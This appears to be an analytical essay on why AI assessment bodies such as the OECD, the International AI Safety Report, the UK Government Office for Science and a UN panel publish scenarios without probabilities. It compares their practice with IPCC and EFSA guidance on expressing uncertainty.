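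Robust decision making suggests looking for another option. The government could, for example, spend 2 now on preparations and complete the safeguard only if acceleration begins. In that case, completing it in a hurry would cost 13 and the delay would cause damage of 5, bringing the total to 20 with the preparations included.

| Option | Cost without acceleration | Cost with acceleration | Average cost if p is 2% | Average cost if p is 40% |
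|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Buy the safeguard now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare and wait | 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

At any probability between 2% and 40%, preparing is either the cheapest option or within 0.4 of the cheapest, so the government can act even if the experts still disagree.

This works only if the government notices the acceleration in time. If it missed one acceleration in five, it would pay 102 for each one it missed, and the average cost of waiting when progress accelerates would rise from 20 to 36.4. Buying the safeguard immediately would then be cheaper whenever p was above 23%, so the choice would again depend on the disputed value of p.

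### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Each event added to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the full sequence has only about a 35% chance. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in a 1983 paper.

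In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. A suspension must be at least as probable as a suspension and an invasion together, since it could happen with or without an invasion. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for a suspension and an invasion.

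The same forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. In both cases, the added event was a possible cause of the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* applies the finding to futurists, whose stories about the future may seem more plausible as they add details, even though each detail makes the story less probable.

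The answers about Poland have a more charitable explanation. Different people saw the two versions, and the one that mentioned an invasion reminded its readers of a way relations might break down. The others may not have thought of it, and their estimate of 0.14% may have been too low. But this cannot explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They also asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Every student answered both questions, and 65% gave a higher figure for the second.

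The forecasters probably made both mistakes, and both matter for AI. Someone asked only for the probability of an AI catastrophe may overlook a route to it and answer too low, while someone who has just read a gripping account of one route may answer too high. An assessor could give experts several scenarios to remind them of the routes, then ask how likely a catastrophe is by any route.

Small changes to the question also helped. When students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the share making the error fell from 65% to 31%. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages lowered it to 25%, and making both changes lowered it to 11%. Scenario writers could likewise ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain each main event, before counting how many contain all of them. The improvement might be smaller for AI, which is a much less familiar subject than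 heart attacks.

The choice of plot can mislead readers too. The RAND report cites research showing that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to stories in which small changes add up. A set of AI scenarios could therefore lead officials to plan for a sudden catastrophe and neglect a slow loss of jobs or skills.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000, the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, with 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, produced with six computer models. The report recommends scenarios for systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or poorly understood, and it does not call any of the 40 the most likely. The IPCC then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. The top of its previous range had been 3.5°C, but the IPCC could not say how likely any part of the new range was.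 In 2001, climate scientists argued about these missing probabilities.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that May in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people who wanted to combat global warming first had to assess how likely it was. According to the IPCC (2007), he and a group led by John Reilly feared that users would otherwise pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally probable. Some high-emissions scenarios also looked less likely than others because they combined rapid growth in both population and income per person.

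Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* in July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted scientists to "research all the potential outcomes, not try to guess which is likeliest to occur." Future emissions depend on choices that societies have yet to make, and the century can't be repeated to measure how often they choose coal, so in their view a probability for such choices would not be meaningful. The IPCC adds that the lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review.

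Schneider's fear came true within weeks. On 20 July, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published probabilities for future warming in *Science*. The IPCC had given no weights for its emissions scenarios, so they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Their range was 1.7 to 4.9°C. Reilly's group, using other methods, put the 90% limits at 1.1 and 4.5°C. Both ranges end well below 5.8°C, the top of the IPCC's range, so a reader who thought that much warming was as likely as a middle value was probably too worried.

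Giving every scenario equal weight is hard to justify, because the resulting probabilities depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers happened to write. If the modellers had added five more versions of a coal-heavy future, the probability of high emissions would have risen without any new evidence about coal.

Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that no data could produce an objective probability for emissions in 2100, but an expert can give a subjective one without repeated experiments. The scenarios already left out new climate policies, so she could estimate emissions assuming no such policies and wouldn't have to predict whether governments will act on her report.

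Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took a position between the two in 2004. They pointed out that any exact scenario has almost no chance of coming true, because there are infinitely many possible futures. But one scenario can be more or less likely than another if each is taken to represent a group of similar futures. They still denied that anyone could derive an objective probability distribution from a set of scenarios.

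In another part of its 2007 assessment, the IPCC recorded arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios, without choosing between them. If experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques that help experts control their biases. But experts' probabilities may misrepresent uncertainty this deep. Both arguments can be right, but an expert's estimate would have to be very poor to be worse than a reader's guess.

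### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate modellers later adopted four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it reaches in 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning the course the world would follow if governments did nothing new.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. They wrote that RCP8.5 was intended to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. It led to about 5°C of warming, whereas they expected about 3°C under the policies then in place.

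The mistake is understandable, because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy. Researchers who wanted to study the effects of doing nothing had to use it. Schneider himself had done something similar in 2009, when he called the most fossil-intensive of the earlier scenarios "business as usual", although all of those scenarios had been presented as "equally sound".

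Mistaking an unlikely scenario for the expected one can considerably distort policy advice. Suppose a set of measures would limit warming to 2°C. They appear to prevent 3°C of warming compared with RCP8.5, but they prevent only 1°C compared with the course that Hausfather and Peters expected. RCP8.5 is still useful to an engineer checking whether a dam would survive a very bad case. A note that the pathway was unlikely would have warned other readers without making it less useful to the engineer.

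### What readers can make of AI scenarios

When AI scenarios are published without probabilities, readers have to guess them. Someone who divides the probability evenly will give each of the OECD's four scenarios 25% and each of the UK Government Office for Science's five scenarios 20%. Their estimate for rapid progress then depends partly on how many scenarios the report includes. Another reader may take the middle scenario as the expected one, or treat a year in a title as the forecast, as many did with *AI 2027*.

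Choosing scenarios can also imply judgments of likelihood that the authors did not intend. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI research becomes automated. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It describes the results as "not predictive", but discarding a future as implausible requires judging how likely it is.

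CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful AI model and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is a sensible reason for a planning exercise. But people who read only the stories will see misuse in every future with powerful open models, and may conclude that such models usually lead to misuse.

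A scenario without dates or thresholds is hard to check, like any other vague forecast. CFG avoids some of this vagueness by defining its answers. For example, it counts AI research as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast, and it calls a developer a clear front-runner if the developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

Definitions like these help readers find mistakes. CFG's main list defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but a later explanation defines it as at least one year. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if CFG had written only "slim lead".

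A threshold also needs a baseline and a date. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, which suggests that AI research had not yet become three times as fast. But AI tools were already helping researchers in 2025, and CFG's definition does not specify a baseline. It also sets no deadline, so if AI research is not three times as fast by 2040, someone could still claim that it soon will be.

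### The case for leaving probabilities out

Scenario planners have good reasons for leaving out probabilities. According to the RAND report, decision-makers often reject projections they find unexpected or uncomfortable. A set of scenarios that mixes familiar and unwelcome futures can get them to consider both. A busy official might skip an unwelcome scenario labelled "12%", even though a 12% chance would be enough to justify the safeguard that costs 10.

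Probabilities can also start arguments that a government doesn't need to settle. A company that opposes the safeguard has an incentive to argue for 5%, and campaigners who want it have an incentive to argue for 50%. The two sides might agree sooner on a plan that works reasonably well in either case. Lempert and colleagues add that decision-makers tend to treat any published distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even one meant only to summarise information. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still maintains that the search for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change.

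These arguments are stronger against a single consensus probability than against all probabilities. An assessment body could say that one scenario is at least twice as likely as another, as Dessai and Hulme's position would allow, or that none of its scenarios describes the expected course. It could also publish a break-even probability without estimating whether the actual probability is higher. Calculating the break-even point requires some knowledge of costs, which differ between governments, but the body could work through a few typical cases and let each government put in its own figures.

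### Indicators with deadlines

Scenario planners also recommend indicators, or signposts: events that show which scenario is unfolding. An indicator is informative only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts think an AI system has an 80% chance of completing a month-long software project by the end of 2027 if progress is accelerating, and a 20% chance if it is not. If the event happens, a reader should multiply her odds of acceleration by 80/20 = 4.

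| Probability of acceleration at the start | After one such indicator | After two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 40% | 73% | 91% |

After seeing one indicator, the two readers would still disagree about buying the safeguard, because one reader's 8% is below the 10% break-even point. After seeing two, both would buy it, although their probabilities started 20-fold apart and still differ widely. An assessment body that refuses to say how likely acceleration is can therefore still help by publishing how likely each indicator would be in each scenario.

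Experts may also disagree about those probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI, one of the best test questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. An indicator also has to arrive early enough to be useful. Time horizons, for example, would be a poor way to tell a constant doubling time from doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, because the two curves differ by less than a factor of two until early 2028.

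The deadline matters because it is also evidence if the event doesn't happen by then. If 2027 ended without a completed month-long project, the reader who started at 40% should lower her estimate to 14%. Without a date, she would have no reason to lower it at any particular time, and could keep waiting for the event while counting every other sign of fast progress as evidence of acceleration.

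## What have AI assessment bodies done with projections they do not trust?

Between February and July 2026, four bodies reported to governments on the future of AI, and none gave its own odds on whether progress would slow down or speed up. The OECD published its four scenarios for 2030 in February, in the working paper by Hobbs and colleagues. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from over 100 experts, came out the same month and included the OECD's scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios in June. On 1 July, a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

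All four also printed numbers:

| Body | What it gives as numbers | What it gives in words | What it says about likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Growth of inputs, task lengths up to one month, capability scores from 1 to 5 | Four scenarios for 2030 | Too uncertain to assign probabilities |
| International AI Safety Report | Growth of inputs, task lengths up to 2030, survey medians | The OECD's four scenarios | Experts do not agree which is most likely |
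| Government Office for Science | Past measurements, scores from 1 to 5 | Five scenarios for 2030 and seven key findings | Outside the report's scope |
| UN panel | Past measurements, economists' forecasts | One path from the short to the long term | Nothing |

### Reasons for leaving out the odds

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible without giving probabilities, because they found too little evidence to rule any out and the experts whom the OECD consulted had "low confidence in their ability to predict" AI progress. But an expert with low confidence can still spread her probability widely across the scenarios, and "plausible" could mean anything from 2% to 60%. A better reason to omit probabilities is that some experts would have answered 25% for each scenario only because there were four, and readers would have mistaken this for knowledge.

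Bengio and colleagues point to disagreement between experts. Sayash Kapoor, a writer on their report, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, reject probabilities of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. Eli Lifland, an informal reviewer, helped build the *AI 2027* forecast. It would have been hard to find one set of odds that all three accepted, but the report could have included the disagreement, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its skeptics and concerned participants.

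The Government Office for Science's practical reason is that it wants officials to test their policies against every scenario, including the ones they consider unlikely. It also claims, more broadly, that uncertainty of this kind "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

The part about probabilities is true, but it applies to every uncertain event. Someone who knows that a die shows a six one time in six still can't predict the next roll. A probability describes how uncertain something is, and that is often enough to set an insurance premium or choose a policy.

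The part about data fits badly with the office's own experience. In 2023 it treated the future capability of AI as one of its main uncertainties. Three years later it reported that chatbots had developed into agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and it now lists continued growth in capabilities as a finding. The new evidence made some answers about how capable AI will be in 2030 much less likely, though it did not settle the question.

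The office has a stronger argument against giving probabilities, because its five scenarios can overlap and it expects the real future to include elements from each. Probabilities for overlapping futures need not add up to 100%, so five percentages would be hard to interpret. However, the office also groups the scenarios by whether AI in 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These outcomes hardly overlap, so an expert could divide 100 points between them and reserve a few for outcomes the office had not considered. This would be much harder for cooperation between nations, which depends partly on what governments do after reading reports like this one.

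### How the bodies chose their scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science combined workshops with general morphological analysis, a method for working out which values of several variables can occur together. More than 70 experts took part. The office picked five critical uncertainties, which are important factors that are hard to predict, such as AI capability, AI safety and geopolitics. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It compared the outcomes in pairs and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

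The experts did not vote on likelihood, so they could choose an improbable scenario over a probable one if officials would learn more from it. The vote therefore doesn't support giving each of the five scenarios a 20% chance.

For the 2026 set, the office rewrote its evidence and made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because AI could spread widely without destroying many jobs. It now scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Of the five scenarios, two assume slower progress in AI and two assume continued progress. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and most harms stay contained. In "Open Frontier", AI is no more capable but displaces many more workers.

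Some evidence suggests that these pairs are a good idea. The UN panel cites a survey in which economists, AI researchers and other forecasters predicted economic growth for several speeds of AI progress. The vast majority of their disagreement was about what would happen at a given speed. Someone who knew which of the OECD's scenarios would come true might therefore still know little about its economic effects. The OECD's eight variants of its scenarios, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", vary what AI can do, not how society responds.

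The office did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025. When it replaced them, it checked whether the uncertainties were still the right ones and kept them almost unchanged. It could not tell whether its experts had expected too little progress or too much, because they had never said how much they expected. If they had given even rough odds for the capability outcomes, the office would have known in which direction to correct the new set.

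The OECD describes its scenarios with nine indicators, ranging from language and problem solving to physical manipulation. Level 5 on each means human-level performance. The most advanced AI systems of late 2024 were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. Hobbs and colleagues scored every scenario on the same scales, so evaluators can rate real systems in 2030 and see which scenario they most resemble. But the scores can't replace a measured trend, because a step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as a step from 4 to 5. They also can't distinguish superintelligence, one of the OECD's variants, from AI that only matches people, since both would score 5.

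Bengio and colleagues illustrate each scenario with an older technology:

| Scenario | Historical analogue |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Passenger aircraft became much faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Researchers discovered many antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s, then far fewer |
| Progress continues | Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
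| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

Each technology was chosen to fit a scenario, so the examples show that each pattern can happen but not how often it does. To estimate the frequency, a researcher would have to list technologies that had improved exponentially for, say, six years and count how many continued to do so for another five. That would give forecasters a reference class, though they could still disagree about whether AI belongs in it.

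### The one-month cut-off

Hobbs and colleagues end their task-length curves at one month because they assume that the measure stops being meaningful there.

A month-long project usually depends on other people, and its goals may change halfway through. It also has no obvious "human time", because an experienced employee may finish it many times faster than a new one. Timing such projects would be expensive too. If 30 people each did one month-long task, the researchers would have to pay for about 5,000 hours of work and would have only one time for each task.

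METR warns about time horizons above 16 hours for a different reason. It has too few long tasks, which it can fix by adding more. If the OECD is right about the one-month limit, adding longer tasks won't help beyond that point. The OECD's month is about 730 hours, counting nights and weekends, which is about 45 times METR's limit. A large part of the OECD's chart therefore covers task lengths that may well be meaningful but that METR can't yet measure.

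The scenarios give no task lengths beyond the one-month cut-off. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems do many jobs that would take a person a month. For the scenario where progress accelerates, the OECD gives no task length and instead describes systems that pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. Switching to words is sensible where the measure fails. But the OECD's four arrival dates for this scenario rely on the curve well past one month, so Hobbs and colleagues should have attached the same warning to them.

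### Numbers beside the scenarios

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest mixture of formats. Its chapter on capabilities by 2030 contains projections, forecasts from surveys and the OECD's scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues usually label them clearly:

| Subject | Figure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | 125 times more by 2030 | What could happen without hitting hard limits |
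| Length of software tasks at 80% success | Hours by 2027 or 2028, days by 2030 | What follows if the trend continues |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | What experts give a 50% chance |
| Six years of AI progress compressed into two | 20% and 8% | Median probabilities from a pilot study |
| What AI systems can do overall in 2030 | None | "Plausible" |

Projected figures can mislead even for computing power, on which analysts have good data. The same chapter also gives a projection that the largest models could use about 3,000 times more computing power by 2030 if the trend continues. At the growth rate that Bengio and colleagues give, fivefold a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five. The two figures may start from different years, but a reader who remembers only one of them could be wrong by a factor of 25. Hobbs and colleagues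 give a third figure, 10,000, which compares the models of 2030 with GPT-4.

The efficiency figures have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. They say that, at the upper end of this range, AI developers could match today's performance in 2030 with 10 to 100 times less computing power. But a sixfold reduction each year would compound to about 1,300-fold over four years (6⁴). The range of 10 to 100 fits yearly factors of two to three (2⁴ = 16 and 3⁴ = 81).

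The projections still have some use despite both problems. But the problems suggest that the bodies trust numbers about inputs partly because inputs are easy to measure today, even though they may be hard to project accurately four or five years ahead.

### Has the task-length projection held up?

Bengio and colleagues start from AI systems that complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and from a task length that doubles every seven months. They warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many employers and that the test tasks leave out many of the complications of real projects. In another chapter, they give the task length at a 50% success rate as "just over two hours", which supports the suspicion that the OECD's figure of 217 minutes for GPT-5 was a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.

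If the half-hour figure dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the trend reaches one hour in March 2026, four hours in May 2027 and eight hours in December 2027. We can compare this with several measurements from 2026:

- METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour in February, slightly ahead of the trend. METR's new task suite probably explains some of the lead.
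- METR's main figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May was a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon was at least about an hour and a half. That would also be ahead of the trend, but the estimate is rough.
- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos completed all six of the cybersecurity tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.
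- OpenAI estimated in October that its agents, working alone on the company's own research, succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours.

The projection looks sound, and perhaps a little cautious, for the well-specified software tasks it covers. In cybersecurity, AI systems seem to have reached the projected level a year early, though six tasks are weak evidence. On OpenAI's research tasks, they are still far from 80%. An official who wants to know when AI will do "hours-long" work needs to know which kind of work the projection covers.

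She also needs to know how many hours, because going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or 14 months at the assumed pace. Bengio and colleagues used the loose phrase "hours-long", which made their projection much harder to get wrong.

The success rate matters just as much for 2030. If we extend the trend from GPT-5 to January 2030, AI systems could complete tasks of about two working weeks at 80% success and about two and a half working months at 50%. That may be why the chapter uses "days" when it extrapolates the trend and "a month" in the scenario where progress continues, which doesn't specify a success rate.

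### When a survey median goes out of date

The FrontierMath forecasts were much less accurate. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on these mathematics problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July the United Nations panel reported a best score of 88%, so AI had passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early.

The comparison is inexact because Bengio and colleagues call the problems undergraduate-level, while the panel's chart covers three tiers of difficulty. If the experts were thinking only of easier problems, their forecasts were even further off. Forecasters also underestimated AI performance on other benchmarks.

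Readers who relied on the 75% figure would have been badly misled, but they could discover the mistake within five months, which they could not do with a statement that four scenarios are plausible.

Bengio and colleagues also report probabilities for an outcome very close to the acceleration scenario. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That figure is presumably from the superforecasters, since the experts had already said 20%.

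These probabilities would be useful to a government considering the safeguard that is worthwhile above a 10% chance of acceleration. It should adopt the safeguard if it believes the experts, but not if it believes the superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues present the probabilities as evidence about automated research, several pages before the scenarios, so many readers will not connect the two.

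The chapter also lists gaps in the evidence. Researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities, and they don't know how well test results predict performance in real work. They have little evidence about whether data, energy, chips and investment will keep up with demand. They know least about how much AI could speed up its own development and how many people would still have to supervise it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments need plans for several scenarios. These gaps support that conclusion, but an honest forecaster could also respond to them by giving wide probability ranges.

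### The UN panel's single path

The report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is preliminary. The panel plans a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel says on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* that its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

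Its treatment of the future is the least precise of the four. The panel reports that the length of certain software tasks AI can do has been doubling every four to seven months, and adds that if this continues, AI agents "will soon complete tasks" that take programmers days or weeks. It gives no success rate or date, so "soon" could mean any of several dates. If the trend continues from Claude Opus 4.6, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks between September 2026 and February 2027, and an 80% success rate between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the doubling time.

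Beyond this, the panel describes "possible future" trajectories in words. Reasoning models and early agents spread in the short term, networks of agents and better robots follow in the medium term, and self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" come in the long term. The panel puts no years on these stages. It mentions shortages of energy and data but doesn't describe a future in which they halt progress. Although the heading calls these trajectories possible, the panel gives only one sequence, and it reads as a forecast. The OECD, by comparison, includes a scenario in which progress stalls, which at least reminds readers that this could happen.

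The panel also includes "established governance frameworks" in the medium term, although it warns elsewhere that governance is failing to keep up with AI. It may have meant this as a hope or as a forecast, and it would have had to decide which in order to give a probability.

The panel is more open about economic forecasts. It reports estimates of less than 1% extra productivity over ten years, estimates of 5% to 7% extra GDP, and one scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold. It says these forecasts span an order of magnitude. That is roughly the gap between 0.66% and 7%, but a tenfold rise in output is a gain of 900%, so the full range is far wider.

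It then gives a survey median to anchor the range. According to the main text, AI will add about 1.2% a year to productivity by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly. A footnote gives the same figures as total factor productivity growth, which would include growth from sources other than AI. If the footnote is right, the main text greatly exaggerates what the forecasters expected from AI. The US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility expects 0.2.

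The UN panel lists gaps in its evidence, including the effects of AI on productivity, jobs, the environment and biological weapons. It does not list the pace of AI progress, although Bengio and colleagues put it first and Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel. A government that read only the UN report might conclude that scientists know where AI is heading and are unsure only about its consequences.

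### Do the authors favour a scenario?

AI assessment bodies generally use numbers for inputs and for trends over the next few years, and words for AI's eventual capabilities and effects. This is defensible because projecting a few more doublings goes only modestly beyond the data, while whether progress will stall or accelerate is a structural uncertainty that the data can't yet reduce much.

The main objection is that the authors must have some opinion about which scenarios are more likely, and readers can't see it. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expects global competition to continue, yet its most balanced scenario, "Augmented Growth", relies on strong international cooperation. The office also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts somewhat against "Open Frontier". An attentive official could infer that the office considers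 both scenarios less likely than some of the others, but not how much less likely, or whether the office had noticed the implication.

The Government Office for Science also finds that AI is expected to become the main source of growth in British productivity, but it gives neither a size nor a date. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it disagrees with the Office for Budget Responsibility. The budget office's figure of 0.2 points a year would make AI the main source only if nothing else added as much, though its suggestion that AI could add up to 0.8 points within ten years may be consistent with the finding.

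An overall forecast can reveal hidden weights too. Suppose the forecasters in the UN panel's survey expected productivity to grow by 1% a year in every future without rapid AI progress, and by 1.95% with it. If w is the weight they give to rapid progress, their overall forecast of 1.2% implies:

1.95w + 1(1 − w) = 1.2, so w ≈ 0.21

The 1% is invented, and medians don't combine as neatly as averages. But anyone who forecasts growth across all futures has to weight those futures somehow, so a body that publishes the overall figure has used weights even if it never mentions them.

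Odds would also help readers update. The OECD used information up to October 2025, and in its stall scenario AI stays at roughly its level then. Since then, METR's highest 50% time horizon has risen from less than four hours to at least 16, and the best FrontierMath score has more than doubled. Progress did not stall straight away, though it could still stall in 2027. A reader should now consider the scenario less likely than the OECD did, but the OECD gave no odds to revise.

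Assessment bodies could publish probabilities without reaching a consensus. The OECD could have asked each expert it consulted to divide 100 points between the four scenarios, then published all the answers. The UN panel could do the same, since it already says that no member has to endorse every statement in its report. The drawbacks are that newspapers would probably quote the average and ignore the spread, and governments might pressure the experts they had nominated. Publishing the answers anonymously would reduce that pressure. If most experts answered 25% for every scenario, readers would at least learn that those experts had no favourite.

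All four bodies left out the odds, but they did not decide independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for leaving odds out than four separate decisions would be. Seven of the nine outside experts whom Hobbs and colleagues thank by name also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, six as senior advisers and Bengio as chair. Two other senior advisers to that report sit with Bengio on the UN panel. The Government Office for Science developed its scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, which also provides staff for the report.

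## What have climate and economic bodies done in the same position?

Climate scientists and economists have advised governments about uncertain futures for much longer than AI assessors have. Some assessment bodies outside AI have written rules about when to give a number, and several have had to decide in public what to do with a model they no longer trusted.

### The IPCC puts confidence before probability

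Mastrandrea and colleagues, whose guidance note supplied the ladder of precision, also tell IPCC authors how to decide the highest rung they can use. These authors rate their evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high.

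Confidence measures how far the authors trust a finding, and they are not allowed to treat it as a probability. They report probabilities on a separate likelihood scale, which uses terms such as "likely". For example, a 50% chance of rain deserves high confidence if it comes from a well-tested weather model, even though nobody knows whether it will rain, while a 99% chance from an untested model deserves low confidence.

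IPCC authors should state a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If their confidence is lower, they normally report only the confidence level. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report their ratings of the evidence and agreement instead of a confidence level. Readers who see a probability in an IPCC report can therefore usually assume that good evidence supports it.

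Under the note, authors should judge causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. This would help with many claims about AI. A panel might have high confidence that AI progress would speed up if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, but low confidence that they will be able to do so by 2030. If the panel rated the whole chain "medium confidence", readers would not learn about either judgment.

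Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

### EFSA asks for a number first

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, takes the opposite approach. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells experts to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible as a probability, then describe in words any they could not include. They don't have to quantify each uncertainty separately.

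The experts must first define the question precisely enough that some study or procedure could settle it, at least in principle. This includes replacing or defining words such as "high" and "safe". Any clear conclusion then answers a yes-or-no question, and an expert can give that answer a probability even if she reached it without calculation.

An expert who is very unsure can start with the range from 0% to 100% and rule out the probabilities she doesn't find credible. If she can't rule out any, she reports the answer as unknown. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted its verbal scale from the IPCC's, but its main categories don't overlap. EFSA's "likely" means 66% to 90%, while the IPCC's extends to 100%. EFSA also requires authors to print the range beside the word.

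When experts leave an uncertainty out of their probability, they have to say where it comes from, why they couldn't quantify it and what they assumed about it. They may not call it "minor" or "unlikely", because an expert who can say that much has a rough idea of its size and should include it in the probability. An expert who makes no explicit assumption has usually assumed by default that the uncertainty has no effect, as the OBR did with the Employment Rights Act.

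*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives reasons for expressing uncertainty in numbers. Many decisions compare two quantities. If people's estimated exposure to a chemical is 10 and the safe dose is 20, an official needs to know how likely it is that the true exposure exceeds the safe dose. If the experts report only "some uncertainty", she has to make her own rough estimate of that probability, although they know the evidence better. Words can also contain a policy decision, since "no concern" implies that nobody needs to act.

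They think that ratings of evidence and agreement, including the ones Mastrandrea and colleagues use, help experts but are not enough on their own. More evidence can reveal a problem that nobody had considered, which makes experts less certain. Two studies of equal quality can also give intervals of very different widths. The ratings don't show what might happen or how likely it is in either case.

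EFSA's experts raised many objections while trying out a draft for a year. One was that nobody can give the probability that a model is correct. Benford and colleagues agree, since no model is entirely correct, and ask instead how far the model's result might be from the real value. For AI, that would mean asking how far the time horizon in June 2028 might be from 192 hours, not whether the exponential curve is "right". Another objection was that some questions have no evidence at all. Benford and colleagues reply that experts can't give a probability in that case, but they can't draw a scientific conclusion either.

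That answer poses a problem for the AI bodies that called their scenarios "plausible" but declined to give odds. If they know enough to call a future plausible, they can probably rule out part of the range from 0% to 100%. If they can't, they would have to report its likelihood as unknown under EFSA's rules.

One of EFSA's methods would also help with forecasts that multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose experts think there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that a person eats more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. The person can take in more than 2 milligrams of the chemical a day only if at least one of these limits is exceeded, so the chance of taking in that much is below 15%, however the two quantities are related.

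The same sum works for AI in accountancy, where errors in the two inputs are probably correlated because better AI would raise both. If the chance that AI speeds up more than 20% of the work is below 10%, and the chance that it cuts the time for that work by more than half is below 5%, then the chance of a total saving above 10% is below 15%. The forecaster doesn't need to know how strong the correlation is.

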